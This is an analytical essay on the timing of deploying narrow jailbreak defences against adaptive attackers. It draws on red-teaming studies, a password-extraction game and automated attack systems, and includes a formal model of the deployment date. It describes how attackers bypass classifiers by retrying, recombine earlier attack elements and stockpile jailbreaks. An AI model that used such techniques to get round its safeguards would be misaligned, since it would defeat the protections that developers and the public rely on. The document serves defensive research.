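# When to deploy a defence against a specific jailbreak, given that attackers adapt

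## What a narrow defence is, and the argument for holding it back

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, try to stop these models from helping with tasks such as building weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are a paragraph of text that anyone can paste in front of a question, while others take specialists months to find.

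Developers search for jailbreaks, pay outsiders to report them, and build defences against the ones they learn of, but they do not expect to stop them all. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. So defences tend to come one at a time, and developers must decide when to deploy each one. A developer who can block a known technique may do so at once, or may hold the block back until more is at stake, reasoning that attackers who run into a defence learn what they have to get round. This is a practical question. In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic to suspend it for all users for nearly three weeks.

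### Where a defence can sit

Safety training puts the defence inside the model. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline, and it learns to refuse them.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what goes into or comes out of the main model and block what they judge harmful. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, which makes classifiers well suited to quick fixes. But a classifier strict enough to catch most attacks also blocks some innocent requests from ordinary users. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

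In account monitoring, the developer searches past use for patterns of misuse and acts against the accounts behind them. Anthropic lists this offline monitoring alongside training, classifiers and controls on who gets access in a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

For timing, the main difference between these places is what an attacker can see. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead. An attacker can reword the request and try again within seconds, learning a little from each attempt about what the classifier blocks. Monitoring after the event gives the attacker no such signal at the moment of the attack.

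### Three meanings of "narrow"

A narrow defence, as the term is used here, is a safeguard built to stop one known jailbreak technique and its close relatives. Anthropic built one in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's own figures the new classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, a number that leaves open how it fares against altered versions. *Rapid Response* (2024), a research paper, turned the same problem into a benchmark: for each of six attack strategies, a defence gets to observe a few successful attacks and must then stop new ones, including variants of the kind a real attacker might try. Any jailbreak that works although a given defence is in place is a bypass. A bypass that attackers make by altering the technique the defence was built to stop is a resistant variant. (Anthropic treats "bypass"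 and "jailbreak" as synonyms. Keeping them apart helps here, because the argument turns on what attackers do after one particular defence appears.)

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, use "narrow" to mean limited to one subject area. They asked whether a developer could stop a model from helping someone make a bomb if that were the only harm the developer tried to prevent. An answer counted as a failure only if it gave actionable detail well beyond what Wikipedia offers. Such a defence covers one subject but has to hold against every technique, including those nobody has invented yet, so it is far more ambitious than blocking one known technique.

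None of the sixteen models and classifiers they tested met this goal. Each faced up to five kinds of attack and failed against at least one. A model failed if an attack succeeded even once, and a classifier failed if catching every successful jailbreak would have meant refusing more than 5 per cent of ordinary requests.

Part of the experiment is also relevant to narrow defences in the first sense. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to refuse attacks, using 3,725 known examples. None of 321 published bomb-making jailbreaks worked on the trained versions, compared with about 4 per cent on the original. An automated attack that produced prompts similar to the training examples also failed. But a different kind of request, which the researchers had found by hand, still obtained the forbidden content in 10, 50 and 60 per cent of attempts on the three versions. That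 request had worked every time on the original, so the training gave some protection against an unfamiliar attack, though not reliably. The samples were small, with ten answers for each of the standard models.

The team's own classifier outperformed existing ones in many respects. In a public challenge, participants made over 3,000 attempts and found six viable attacks, which the team used to improve the classifier. One of the 321 published jailbreaks then beat it consistently.

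This was a harsh test, since the attackers could read the classifiers' instructions, which the public normally cannot. The models are also two years old, and results since then are mixed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, testers spent over 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defence in work reported in January 2026 and found no universal jailbreak, only more limited ones. In April the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

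"Narrow" can also describe a jailbreak that unblocks only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing frontier models, Davies compares it to a recipe that repeatedly yields harmful and accurate information, as opposed to a single bad answer. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks to be typically of low to moderate severity, because the narrowness limits the attacker. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* objects that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk subjects are still dangerous. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's draft severity scale treats breadth as only one of four axes and lets assessors raise the final grade when a single output is dangerous enough, even if the technique is narrow.

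A narrow defence can target a universal jailbreak. A developer may learn of one technique that unlocks an entire class of behaviour and build a block for that technique alone. The timing of deployment then matters much more than it would for a jailbreak that unlocks one borderline task.

### What the developer can choose

Once the defence is built and tested, the developer can deploy it immediately or withhold it until a stated trigger, such as the release of a more capable model or the first sign that someone is using the jailbreak it targets for a serious attack. The developer needs to set the trigger in advance, because the stakes can always rise further and there will always be a reason to wait longer.

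A third option is hidden deployment, in which the developer uses the defence to detect attacks but hides this from attackers. Valve's anti-cheat system for video games flags a cheater's account immediately but gives the player no sign of it until some variable time later, as described in Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*.

Withholding a defence lets attacks succeed that the developer could have stopped. It also has a small benefit, because it spares ordinary users the extra false alarms the defence would cause. These can be a nuisance. For example, Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier flags innocent coding and debugging requests more often than before.

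Holding back a defence is different from delaying the release of a model. Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from the public for months in 2026, and a blog post from that year, *Beware delaying public deployment*, argues that such delays may do harm when development and use continue inside the company, because the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use then grows. That dispute is about who gets to use a model, whereas a developer deciding when to deploy a defence already has a model in public use. Holding the defence back leaves all of that model's risks in place.

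### The argument for waiting

The case for holding a narrow defence back rests on four premises.

1. Deployment makes bypasses arrive sooner than they otherwise would.
2. A withheld defence keeps most of its value.
3. The harm that the defence could prevent will be much greater later.
4. Once attackers have bypassed the defence, the developer cannot replace it cheaply.

If all four hold, the developer should save the defence, because deploying it now would use up something scarce when it does little good.

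The first three are claims about speed, and each has a monthly rate. The bypass rate, *b*, is how fast a deployed defence loses its effect to bypasses. The decay rate, *w*, is how fast a withheld defence loses its value anyway, for example because attackers drop the technique it was built for. The harm growth rate, *g*, is how fast the preventable harm increases. Waiting looks best when *b* is high, *w* is low and *g* is high.

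A school example shows why the conclusion needs every premise. A teacher discovers how some of her pupils cheat in the weekly quizzes, and she knows a new seating plan that would stop it. Each of the ten quizzes counts for 2 per cent of the grade, and the final exam counts for the other 80 per cent. She lets the cheating go on and saves the seating plan for exam day, because if she introduced it in the third week, pupils would find a way round it before the exam.

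The argument for saving the plan depends on every one of its premises. If pupils who met the new plan would give up cheating, she could use it all term and still have it for the exam. If they will switch to another trick by the summer whatever she does, the saved plan will be useless in the exam. If all eleven papers count the same, she has left ten unprotected to protect one. And if she can think up another seating plan in five minutes, she should use this one now and another in June.

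The problem is older than language models. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, asked when a government should risk exposing a double agent or a cracked code, and when it should keep the asset for a more important event. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted that model to an attacker who holds a secret way into someone's computers. Two probabilities describe the asset. Its Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it survives until the next period if its owner uses it now, and its Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it survives if the owner leaves it alone. The owner picks a threshold and uses the asset only when the stakes reach it. The asset's value *V* then satisfies

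*V* = *p*(*G* + *dSV*) + (1 − *p*)*dPV*

where *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *d* discounts next year's gains against this year's.

In their worked example, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *d* is 0.9, and using the asset halves its chance of survival. When Persistence is only 0.1, the owner does best to use the asset every time, even for a stake of one. When Persistence is 1, an unused asset never spoils, and the owner does best to wait for a four or better. The asset is then worth 7.69, about a fifth more than the 6.36 it is worth under constant use. Rarer and larger stakes raise the threshold, while constant stakes give the owner no reason to wait.

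Axelrod and Iliev conclude that patience is favoured when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and large stakes are rare. These conditions correspond to the first three premises. They do not list the fourth, but it is also in their equation, where an asset that does not survive yields nothing afterwards because the model does not allow for a replacement. The match with premise 3 is imperfect because their stakes vary by chance, whereas the premise is usually that stakes rise steadily as AI models become more capable and so more useful to people who misuse them.

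Attackers can reason the same way. A blog post of July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, assumes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every *h* months, and that its worth to the attacker grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, every *τ* months. The attacker's best delay is then *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months. If capability doubles every 4.3 months, an attacker should hold a jailbreak with a half-life of a year for about thirteen months, but immediately use one with a half-life under three months. The post offers a hunch, but no direct evidence, that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks. If they do, a defence that a developer saves for the dangerous period could immediately face jailbreaks that attackers have saved for the same period.

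The first two premises depend partly on how widely attackers share what they find and on attack prevalence, meaning how many people attempt attacks and how often, whether or not they succeed. A deployed defence still works against everybody else if the person who finds a bypass keeps it private, but posting the bypass on a public forum can make the defence useless. Sharing can also make a withheld defence less effective, since attackers may pass round newer techniques that they worked out on other companies' models. Prevalence matters because each attempt that a deployed defence blocks gives someone a reason to look for a variant that gets past it, and each attempt on an undefended model may turn up a technique that the withheld defence does not cover.

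## Does deploying a defence cause resistant variants?

The first premise of the case for waiting is that deploying a defence makes bypasses arrive sooner. Before deployment, an attacker with a working technique has little reason to change it. Once the technique fails, usually with a visible refusal, the attacker knows that something is different, alters the prompt and tries again. Most alterations fail too, but each failure rules something out, and the attacker uses any success as the starting point for the next attempt. After enough rounds, the attacker has a resistant variant without needing to understand how the defence works.

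How fast attackers adapt depends on the feedback they get and how hard it is to try again. An attacker who can retry immediately and for free can try dozens of alterations in an afternoon, while one who loses an account with each attempt may need weeks.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, write an attack as a function:

Adv(*x*, *e*, *g*; *H*)

Here *x* is the request, *e* is the material the model works on (such as files or web pages), *g* is the attacker's harmful goal, and *H* is everything the attacker has observed so far. Unlike a fixed attack, an adaptive attack uses *H*. Premise 1 holds only if an *H* full of refusals leads attackers to bypasses sooner than an *H* full of easy successes would.

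### What the premise requires

Three claims are easy to run together here.

1. Variants that get past the defence exist.
2. Attackers find them after the developer deploys the defence.
3. Attackers would not have found them, or not as soon, if the developer had held the defence back.

Only the last is a reason to wait. The teacher with the new seating plan may be sure that other ways of cheating exist, and may catch pupils using one two weeks after she moves the desks. But if pupils learn new tricks from friends at other schools every term, they would have known this one by the exam anyway, and she lost nothing by moving the desks early.

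The same ambiguity affects real cases. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 in November 2023 that was robust for its time, and in March 2024 a newly published attack compromised it. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites this to show that defences must keep being updated. The attack came after the defence, as premise 1 predicts, but it would also have done so if researchers had been inventing attacks at a steady rate all along and this one happened to work on GPT-4.

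The bypass rate, *b*, counts every bypass of a deployed defence, including those that would have appeared anyway, so it can overstate the benefit of waiting to deploy. Suppose a deployed defence loses 20 per cent of its effect each month, but attackers who had never encountered it would, by chance, have spread enough new variants to reduce its effect by 15 per cent a month. Holding the defence back would then save 5 percentage points a month rather than 20.

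### How far a defence reaches from one example

If every small change to an attack got past a narrow defence, attackers would hardly need to search for one that works. *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024, includes a benchmark called RapidResponseBench that measures how well a new defence works against attacks other than the one that prompted it. The researchers ran the benchmark's six attack strategies, and an altered version of each, against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with a classifier checking the input.

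They compared five ways of building the defence:

- writing text filters that match the attacks
- retraining the classifier
- training a simpler statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks as examples
- adding protective wording to the user's prompt

All five defences relied on imitated attacks. For each attack strategy, a language model tried 1,000 times to copy the style of the observed attacks for other harmful requests, to give the defence far more examples to learn from than the developer had seen.

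Retraining the classifier worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6 per cent on the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent on the altered versions, with only a slight rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Across original and altered versions together, the retrained classifier let through about 12 per cent of attacks without the imitations and about 1.3 per cent with the full thousand.

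Text filters also cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost far more of their effect on the altered versions. So how narrow a defence is depends partly on the developer's choices, and two developers who see the same single jailbreak can build defences with very different reach.

These results are evidence against the idea that any trivial change will defeat a new block, but they do not show how attackers respond to one. The researchers fixed the altered versions in advance, and nobody then studied the finished defence and tried other attacks. The benchmark therefore measures how far a defence generalises. The paper acknowledges that attackers who learn which defence is in use may be able to design attacks around its peculiarities.

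The 15-fold reduction also matters less if attackers can retry. Suppose a variant worked 60 per cent of the time before the defence and works 4 per cent of the time now. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 17 of them has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks one prompt will probably block near copies of it, which lowers the attacker's chance of success, while learning from each failure raises it.

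### Attackers that keep learning

Le and colleagues tested attackers of that second sort, using two automated systems, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. These query a defended model, read its answers and refine their prompts, up to a fixed number of queries for each harmful request. The targets were three open models current in 2026. The researchers compared their own adaptive defence with fixed ones, including Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored memory. Each time an attack gets past the adaptive defence, an AI judge diagnoses what went wrong and the system writes a new rule. It then adds that rule to the model's instructions when a similar request comes in.

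The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Target model | Attack system | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-evolving defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
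| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of a set of pre-written attacks from about 26 per cent to 8 per cent, but it made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo, which adapts its attacks. Le and colleagues conclude that fixed defences let attacks through once the attacker adapts. But DeepSeek V4 Flash was by far the easiest of the three models to attack, and the results on the other two were less stark. On Kimi K3, for example, SafeHarbor halved the success rate of X-Teaming even though the attacker adapted throughout.

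They also counted how many rounds AutoDAN-Turbo needed on 100 harmful requests to the DeepSeek model. With no defence, it succeeded on 98, at a median of three rounds. Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor each raised the median to four, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 100 requests against Llama Guard 3 and 93 against SafeHarbor. The self-evolving defence limited it to 10 successes, at a median of 11.5 rounds.

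AutoDAN-Turbo needed about three rounds of trial and error even with no added defence, because the model's own safety training refused some requests. This matters for premise 1 because the system was adapting from the start, and the added defence gave it about one more round of work. The fixed defences were also broad, and nobody built them to stop these two attack systems, so the experiment never shows a block working and then failing, which is what the case for waiting describes.

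A smaller experiment comes closer to that. Le and colleagues let their defence learn from the first 100 requests in a stream, then froze it while X-Teaming continued to attack GLM-5.2. Over the stream, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4 per cent of the time with no defence, 13.4 per cent with the frozen defence and 9.4 per cent with one that kept learning. The frozen defence thus cut the success rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for the one that kept learning. If attackers quickly found ways around a fixed defence, the success rate against the frozen one should have risen back towards 23.4 per cent.

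That is one run with one automated attacker, and the figures are cumulative, so a decline towards the end could be hard to see. The results also come from the people who built the winning system. Still, the results are mild evidence against a very high *b*.

### Training attacker and defender in turn

Wang, Qin and their co-authors alternately trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker was given strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaking. The defender was a model with unusually strong safety training. They tested on 100 harmful goals that the attacker had not trained on, and counted the defence as having failed on a goal if any of eight attempts succeeded.

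The attacker initially succeeded on 55 per cent of the goals, and on 73 per cent after practising against the defender. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked, which cut the same attacker's success rate to 4 per cent. Practising against the improved defender raised that rate to 9 per cent, and further training of the defender lowered it to 7 per cent.

The 4 per cent result is relevant to premise 1 because the attacker had never practised against the improved defender, yet could already bypass it on four of 100 goals. Practice against the new defence raised this to nine. Contact with the defence therefore explains at most about five of the nine bypasses, and with only 100 goals, even that difference could be due to chance. Isolating the effect of contact would require a second attacker that had the same amount of extra practice against the old defender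 and then faced the new one for the first time.

The researchers also tested each generation of the attacker on a separate safety-trained model that was not part of the contest. The attacker succeeded 39 per cent of the time before any practice, 57 per cent after practising against the original defender, and 60 per cent after further practice against the improved one. Nearly all of the gain came before the improved defence existed. An attacker can evidently get better on one model and use the skill on another, and in that case withholding a defence from the second model does not slow the attacker down.

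One reason for the small gain in the second round may be that the procedure trains the attacker on its own successes, and it had few against the improved defender. A defence that lets a third of attempts through provides many more examples to learn from than one that blocks nearly everything. If the same holds for people, the weaker defence could lose its effect faster.

Success also depended heavily on the attacker's ability. An ordinary seven-billion-parameter model used as the attacker succeeded on 8 per cent of goals after the first round, while a model of the same size trained to reason step by step reached 52 per cent. The models in this experiment are well behind those available in late 2026, and attackers get better models whether or not a developer deploys a particular defence. Some of the bypasses that follow a deployment will therefore be due to better models rather than to the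 deployment.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the successful attacks by type. The most common type in the first round made up less than 5 per cent of successes in the second, and other types took its place. Overall success had also fallen from 73 per cent to single figures, so the other types could have gained share without becoming more common in absolute terms. The shift therefore does not by itself show resistance spreading through a population.

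### People facing live defences

Human attackers, unlike automated ones, can get bored or curious. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports data on people playing an online game in which they try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. For a little over five weeks in October and November 2024, the researchers ran the game as a randomised trial. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot, and shuffled the order of the middle levels, each of which had a different defence. The trial produced about 280,000 prompts from some 15,000 players.

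In the version with GPT-4 and an open-ended chatbot, successful players needed 1.4 attempts on average when there was no defence. A one-line instruction to keep the password secret raised the average to 4.7. The averages were 14, 16 and 34 on the three middle levels and 87 on the final level, which combined the defences. Many players gave up, and 93 per cent of sessions against the strongest of the middle defences ended without the password.

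These numbers support premise 1 better than any of the automated experiments do. A session ends when the player gets the password or stops trying, so a player who meets no defence explores almost nothing. A player who persists against a strong defence writes dozens of prompts, some of which work, and would not have done this extra searching without the defence. Like players on the first level, attackers with a working jailbreak presumably have no reason to look further.

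The game cannot show how much this matters elsewhere. Players had come to beat the defences, and each level's description hinted at the kind of defence they faced. Someone who wants the forbidden output may instead go to another company's model. That means fewer attacks on the defence, but it doesn't make the public safer. The trial also had no group that kept attacking an undefended chatbot, so it cannot show how many of the successful prompts players would have written anyway.

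It does show that bypasses tend to be specific to one defence. The researchers took the last prompt from each session on the middle levels, dropped those that the one-line instruction already stopped, and submitted the rest to all three defences. About 87 per cent of the prompts failed against at least one defence, and 14.5 per cent failed against all three. If players had developed a variant against one defence, another would often have stopped it. A developer with several layers of defence therefore does not necessarily lose the others when an attacker bypasses one. However, people wrote these prompts against one defence at a time, and players who faced the combination adapted to that too.

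Locking attackers out after repeated failures might also disrupt their search directly. Pfister and colleagues calculated that locking a player out after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that got past every defence. The game did not enforce such a limit, and a real attacker could open a new account, but the calculation shows how much the successful players relied on repeated failed attempts.

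Lakera's website summary of *Gandalf the Red* (2025) quotes one of the researchers saying of the defences that "eventually they all fall". The paper's data don't fully support this, because nobody beat the final level in the version with GPT-4o mini and an open-ended chatbot. However, few players reached that level, so the exception may not mean much.

### Old elements in new jailbreaks

How easily attackers find a variant depends on whether they can build it from elements of earlier attacks. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine such elements. They analysed 32 attack papers published over two years and used an automated process to break the attacks down into a compact dictionary of basic skills. They could then describe attacks that they hadn't used to build the dictionary as combinations of a few of its skills, and the descriptions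 improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

Suppose that each jailbreak combines three elements from a dictionary of 20, which gives 1,140 possible jailbreaks. After seeing one of them, a developer could build a defence that recognises all or part of it. A defence that recognises only the exact combination stops one jailbreak, one that recognises a particular pair of elements stops 18, and one that recognises a single element stops 171. In practice, most combinations would not work, and a defence that reacts to a single element will also block many innocent requests that contain it.

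The hypothesis bears on both sides of the timing question. If it is true, resistant variants are easy to make. An attacker whose combination stops working can put together a different one from elements that are already public, without needing a new idea, so *b* could be high for a defence that matches one exact combination. But those elements are public whether or not the developer deploys anything. Other attackers are recombining them against other models, and some of the results will get past a defence that those attackers have never met. This suggests that the third claim is false for many variants, even where the first two are true.

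It also gives developers a way to extend a defence's reach. Dabas and colleagues trained models on varied combinations of skills instead of individual attacks, and report substantially better resistance to attacks outside the training, including ones spread over several turns of conversation. Covering more skills helped more than adding data. Le and colleagues found something similar when they built their system in stages. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target, storing past successful attacks for the model to consult cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98 to 42 per cent. Turning the stored attacks into general rules lowered it to 28 per cent, and grouping related rules under broader ones lowered it to 18 per cent.

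I would not lean too hard on the dictionary itself.

The 32 papers come from academic researchers who read one another's work, so they may reuse ideas more than private attackers do. It is also easier to describe an existing attack as a combination of old elements than to predict the next combination.

### Do patches leave similar routes open?

A common complaint about narrow defences is that the model still has the harmful knowledge and will give it to someone who asks in the right way, so blocking one way of asking sends attackers to the next. There is good evidence that this happens. When Wang and colleagues trained their defender on the first round of attacks, it became immune to a published attack that had worked 68.5 per cent of the time. But another attack, which was outside the training, succeeded every time before it and 96 per cent of the time afterwards.

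*Rapid Response* gives earlier examples. Representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal workings so that it cannot easily produce harmful output, improved robustness substantially, but people publicly broke it within hours of its release. In image recognition, existing attacks have often defeated a new defence once someone tuned them properly. The image-recognition cases can support either answer to whether deployment causes resistant variants, because the attacks already existed but tuning them required access to the defence.

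Patches may add up, which would answer the complaint. After the second round of training, the success rate of the attack that had stayed at 96 per cent fell to 38 per cent, although the defender had still never trained on that attack. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that each patch also blocks some similar attacks, and that a developer who keeps patching leaves attackers with fewer and fewer options.

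Even if the complaint is entirely right, it is a poor argument for waiting. Showing that attackers get round patches quickly is not enough, because saving a defence makes sense only if they would wear it down before the dangerous period but not as soon as the period starts. For example, a developer might expect a dangerous period to begin in six months and last for three. If attackers halve a deployed defence's effect every day, a defence saved for that period will be nearly worthless by the end of its first week. If they take ten years to halve it, the developer can deploy it now and still have about 97 per cent of its effect in six months. With a half-life of three months, however, a defence deployed today would be down to a quarter of its effect by the start of the period, while a saved one would start at full strength and still have half left at the end.

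### What evidence from a real patch would look like

None of these experiments studies a public model both before and after a real patch. The benchmark doesn't include attackers who respond to defences, the automated contests don't involve the public, and the game has no comparison group of attackers who continue without facing a defence. A before-and-after study would provide much of the missing evidence if it also tracked a similar model that did not get the patch.

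Suppose outside testers find two new jailbreaks a month on each of two models, and then one developer deploys a patch. Over the following months, testers find six a month on the patched model and four on the other. The patch accounts for about two of the four extra jailbreaks a month on the patched model, since the unpatched model also had two extra, perhaps because of better attack tools. If we compared only before and after on the patched model, we would wrongly attribute all four to the patch. A study would also need to count attempts, because more people attacking would produce more discoveries even if none of them got better at it.

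A developer could get a clearer answer by deploying a new defence to a random half of its accounts for a month. It would then run the jailbreaks from the other half against the defence offline and count how many got through. Attackers would have found these bypasses without encountering the defence. If the defended half had produced many more bypasses for the same number of attackers, the difference would be the effect of deployment, which is what premise 1 is about. Attackers in the two halves might share what they found, which would make the comparison less reliable. The experiment would also leave half of the attacks unblocked for the month, but a developer who was already planning to withhold the defence would otherwise leave all of them unblocked.

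## Does a withheld defence keep its value?

Even if deploying a defence brings bypasses sooner, waiting helps only if the saved defence still works when the developer uses it, and only if there is more harm to prevent by then. These are premises 2 and 3 of the case for waiting, and they have to be judged together. A defence that loses a tenth of its value every month it goes unused is worth saving if the harm doubles monthly, but not if the harm stays level.

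### A model of the deployment date

A small model illustrates how the rates combine, using inputs that are assumed rather than fitted to data. In it, a developer has one defence and picks one date to deploy it. After *T* months the defence stops mattering, perhaps because the developer retires the AI model it protects.

The harm that the defence could prevent starts at one unit a month and grows at rate *g*. While the developer withholds the defence, it loses value at rate *w*. If the developer deploys it in month *s*, it has exp(−*ws*) of its original value left at that point, and from then on it loses value at rate *b*. The total harm it prevents is

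*V*(*s*) = ∫ exp(*gt* − *ws* − *b*(*t* − *s*)) *dt*, taken from *t* = *s* to *t* = *T*

To find the best date, suppose the developer is ready to deploy in month *s* and considers holding off for one more day. The cost is whatever the defence would have prevented that day, which comes to exp((*g* − *w*)*s*) per month of delay. The benefit is that the defence spends the day losing value at the slower storage rate, so everything it does afterwards is worth a little more. That benefit is (*b* − *w*)*V*(*s*) per month of delay. When a lot of harm lies ahead, the benefit can be larger than the cost. Near the horizon there is little left to protect, so the cost is larger. The best date is the one at which they are equal:

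(*b* − *w*)*V*(*s*) = exp((*g* − *w*)*s*)

Working out the integral and solving for the time left, *T* − *s*, gives the number of months before the horizon at which to deploy:

*A* = ln[(*b* − *w*)/(*g* − *w*)] / (*b* − *g*)

(When *b* equals *g* this becomes 1/(*b* − *w*).)

The formula applies only if waiting can help. If *b* is no greater than *w*, the defence lasts no longer in storage than in use, and the developer should deploy at once. The developer should also deploy at once if *g* is no greater than *w*, because the stored defence loses value at least as fast as the harm grows. If *T* is no greater than *A*, the best date to deploy has already arrived.

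*A* depends only on how far *b* and *g* each are from *w*. In the earlier example, the deployed defence loses 20 per cent of its effect each month but would have lost 15 per cent anyway. If harm doubles every four months, *A* is about 35 months. The developer should therefore deploy today unless the horizon is nearly three years away, even though a loss of 20 per cent a month seems rapid.

*A* also does not depend on *T*, so if a developer moves the horizon a month later every month, the right date will always be in the future and they will never deploy.

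### A worked example

Suppose the horizon is 12 months, harm doubles every four months (*g* = 0.173), and a deployed defence loses half its effect every three months (*b* = 0.231). If a stored defence never loses value, *A* is 5.0, so the best date is in month 7. Deploying then prevents 14.6 units of harm, while deploying today prevents 8.7, where one unit is a month of harm at today's rate.

A defence deployed today would prevent 5.8 units of harm in the first seven months and 2.9 in the last five. A defence held back for seven months would prevent none in that time and 14.6 in the last five. By waiting, the developer would allow 5.8 units of avoidable harm in order to prevent 11.7 more later. Without any defence, the year's harm would be about 40 units, so most of it would happen whichever date the developer picks.

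That is the best case for waiting, because it sets *w* to zero. The table shows the results if the stored defence also decays. The last column is for a developer who assumes no decay and waits until month 7 regardless.

| Half-life of the stored defence | Best month to deploy | Harm prevented at the best date | Harm prevented from month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 7.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 24 months | 6.2 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
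| 12 months | 5.0 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| 9 months | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 months | Today | 8.7 | 6.5 |

If the defence has a half-life of six months in storage, *A* is 12 and the developer should deploy today. On these inputs, waiting is better only if the defence lasts more than twice as long in storage as in use. Even with a storage half-life of a year, perfect timing prevents only 1.6 units more than deploying today.

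If harm is constant, waiting never helps, even if the defence loses no value while it is withheld. In that case, deploying today prevents 4.1 units of harm, while deploying in month 7 prevents 3.0. The defence wears down in the same way whenever it is deployed, so deploying late only loses the protection it would have given at the end. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who live off stolen credit cards, for whom every month is much the same.

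The horizon is as uncertain as the rates. Suppose the developer plans for month 7, but a new AI model replaces the old one in month 6 and the jailbreak stops working. The saved defence would have prevented nothing, whereas deploying it at the start would have prevented 5.1 units.

### What the model leaves out

Blocked attackers can switch to a technique the defence doesn't cover, so some of the harm still happens. If half of the harm still happens in every month, all the figures in the table halve and the best dates stay the same. If attackers will have more alternatives next spring than they do now, protection next spring is worth less than the model calculates, and the best date moves earlier.

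False alarms, by contrast, are a reason to withhold a classifier, because it causes them only once deployed. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, include a similar loss in a model of cyber weapons. They criticise Axelrod and Iliev for calculating how high the stakes must be to use a weapon, when its owner wants to know the date to use it, and for leaving out the losses that can follow when the target discovers the weapon. They prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink over time, the owner should use the weapon immediately or never. Likewise, if a classifier's false alarms do more harm than the classifier prevents, and neither will change, the developer should scrap it instead of saving it.

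In the model, the developer also has only one defence. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) studies a defender who can update a system as often as it likes, at a fixed cost each time. The attacker sees each update immediately, starts work on it and takes a random length of time to break it. Once it is broken, the defender takes losses until the next update. If the defender knows how long breaking usually takes, its best policy is to update at regular intervals, chosen to give the lowest average loss over time. Saving an update has no advantage here, because using one doesn't leave fewer for later. Premise 4 covers how close AI developers come to that position.

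Finally, the model treats *b* and *w* as fixed, although sharing and attack prevalence can change them.

### How fast the harm grows

The four-month doubling in the example is close to a real trend in capability. The 4.3-month doubling time in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Harm may not grow as fast, because a model that can work alone for twice as long is not obviously twice as useful to a fraudster, who may be limited by how quickly he can move money.

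The post assumes that the value of misuse grows by a fixed amount per doubling, but acknowledges that it could grow faster or slower. If the harm in the worked example rises by one unit every four months instead of doubling, the best date comes earlier, at month 5.3. With no decay in storage, waiting until then prevents 10.1 units of harm, against 7.6 for deploying today. This is an improvement of about a third, compared with more than two thirds when harm doubles. With a storage half-life of a year, the improvement falls to about 5 per cent, which is far too small to rely on when all the inputs are guesses.

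Withholding a defence looks better if the harm a jailbreak could cause rises suddenly as models improve. A model might be useless for some kind of attack until it reaches a certain level of skill, and very useful after that. The developer would then lose little by withholding the defence until shortly before that point. But the developer has to predict when a model will reach it, and the first sign that one has may be a successful attack.

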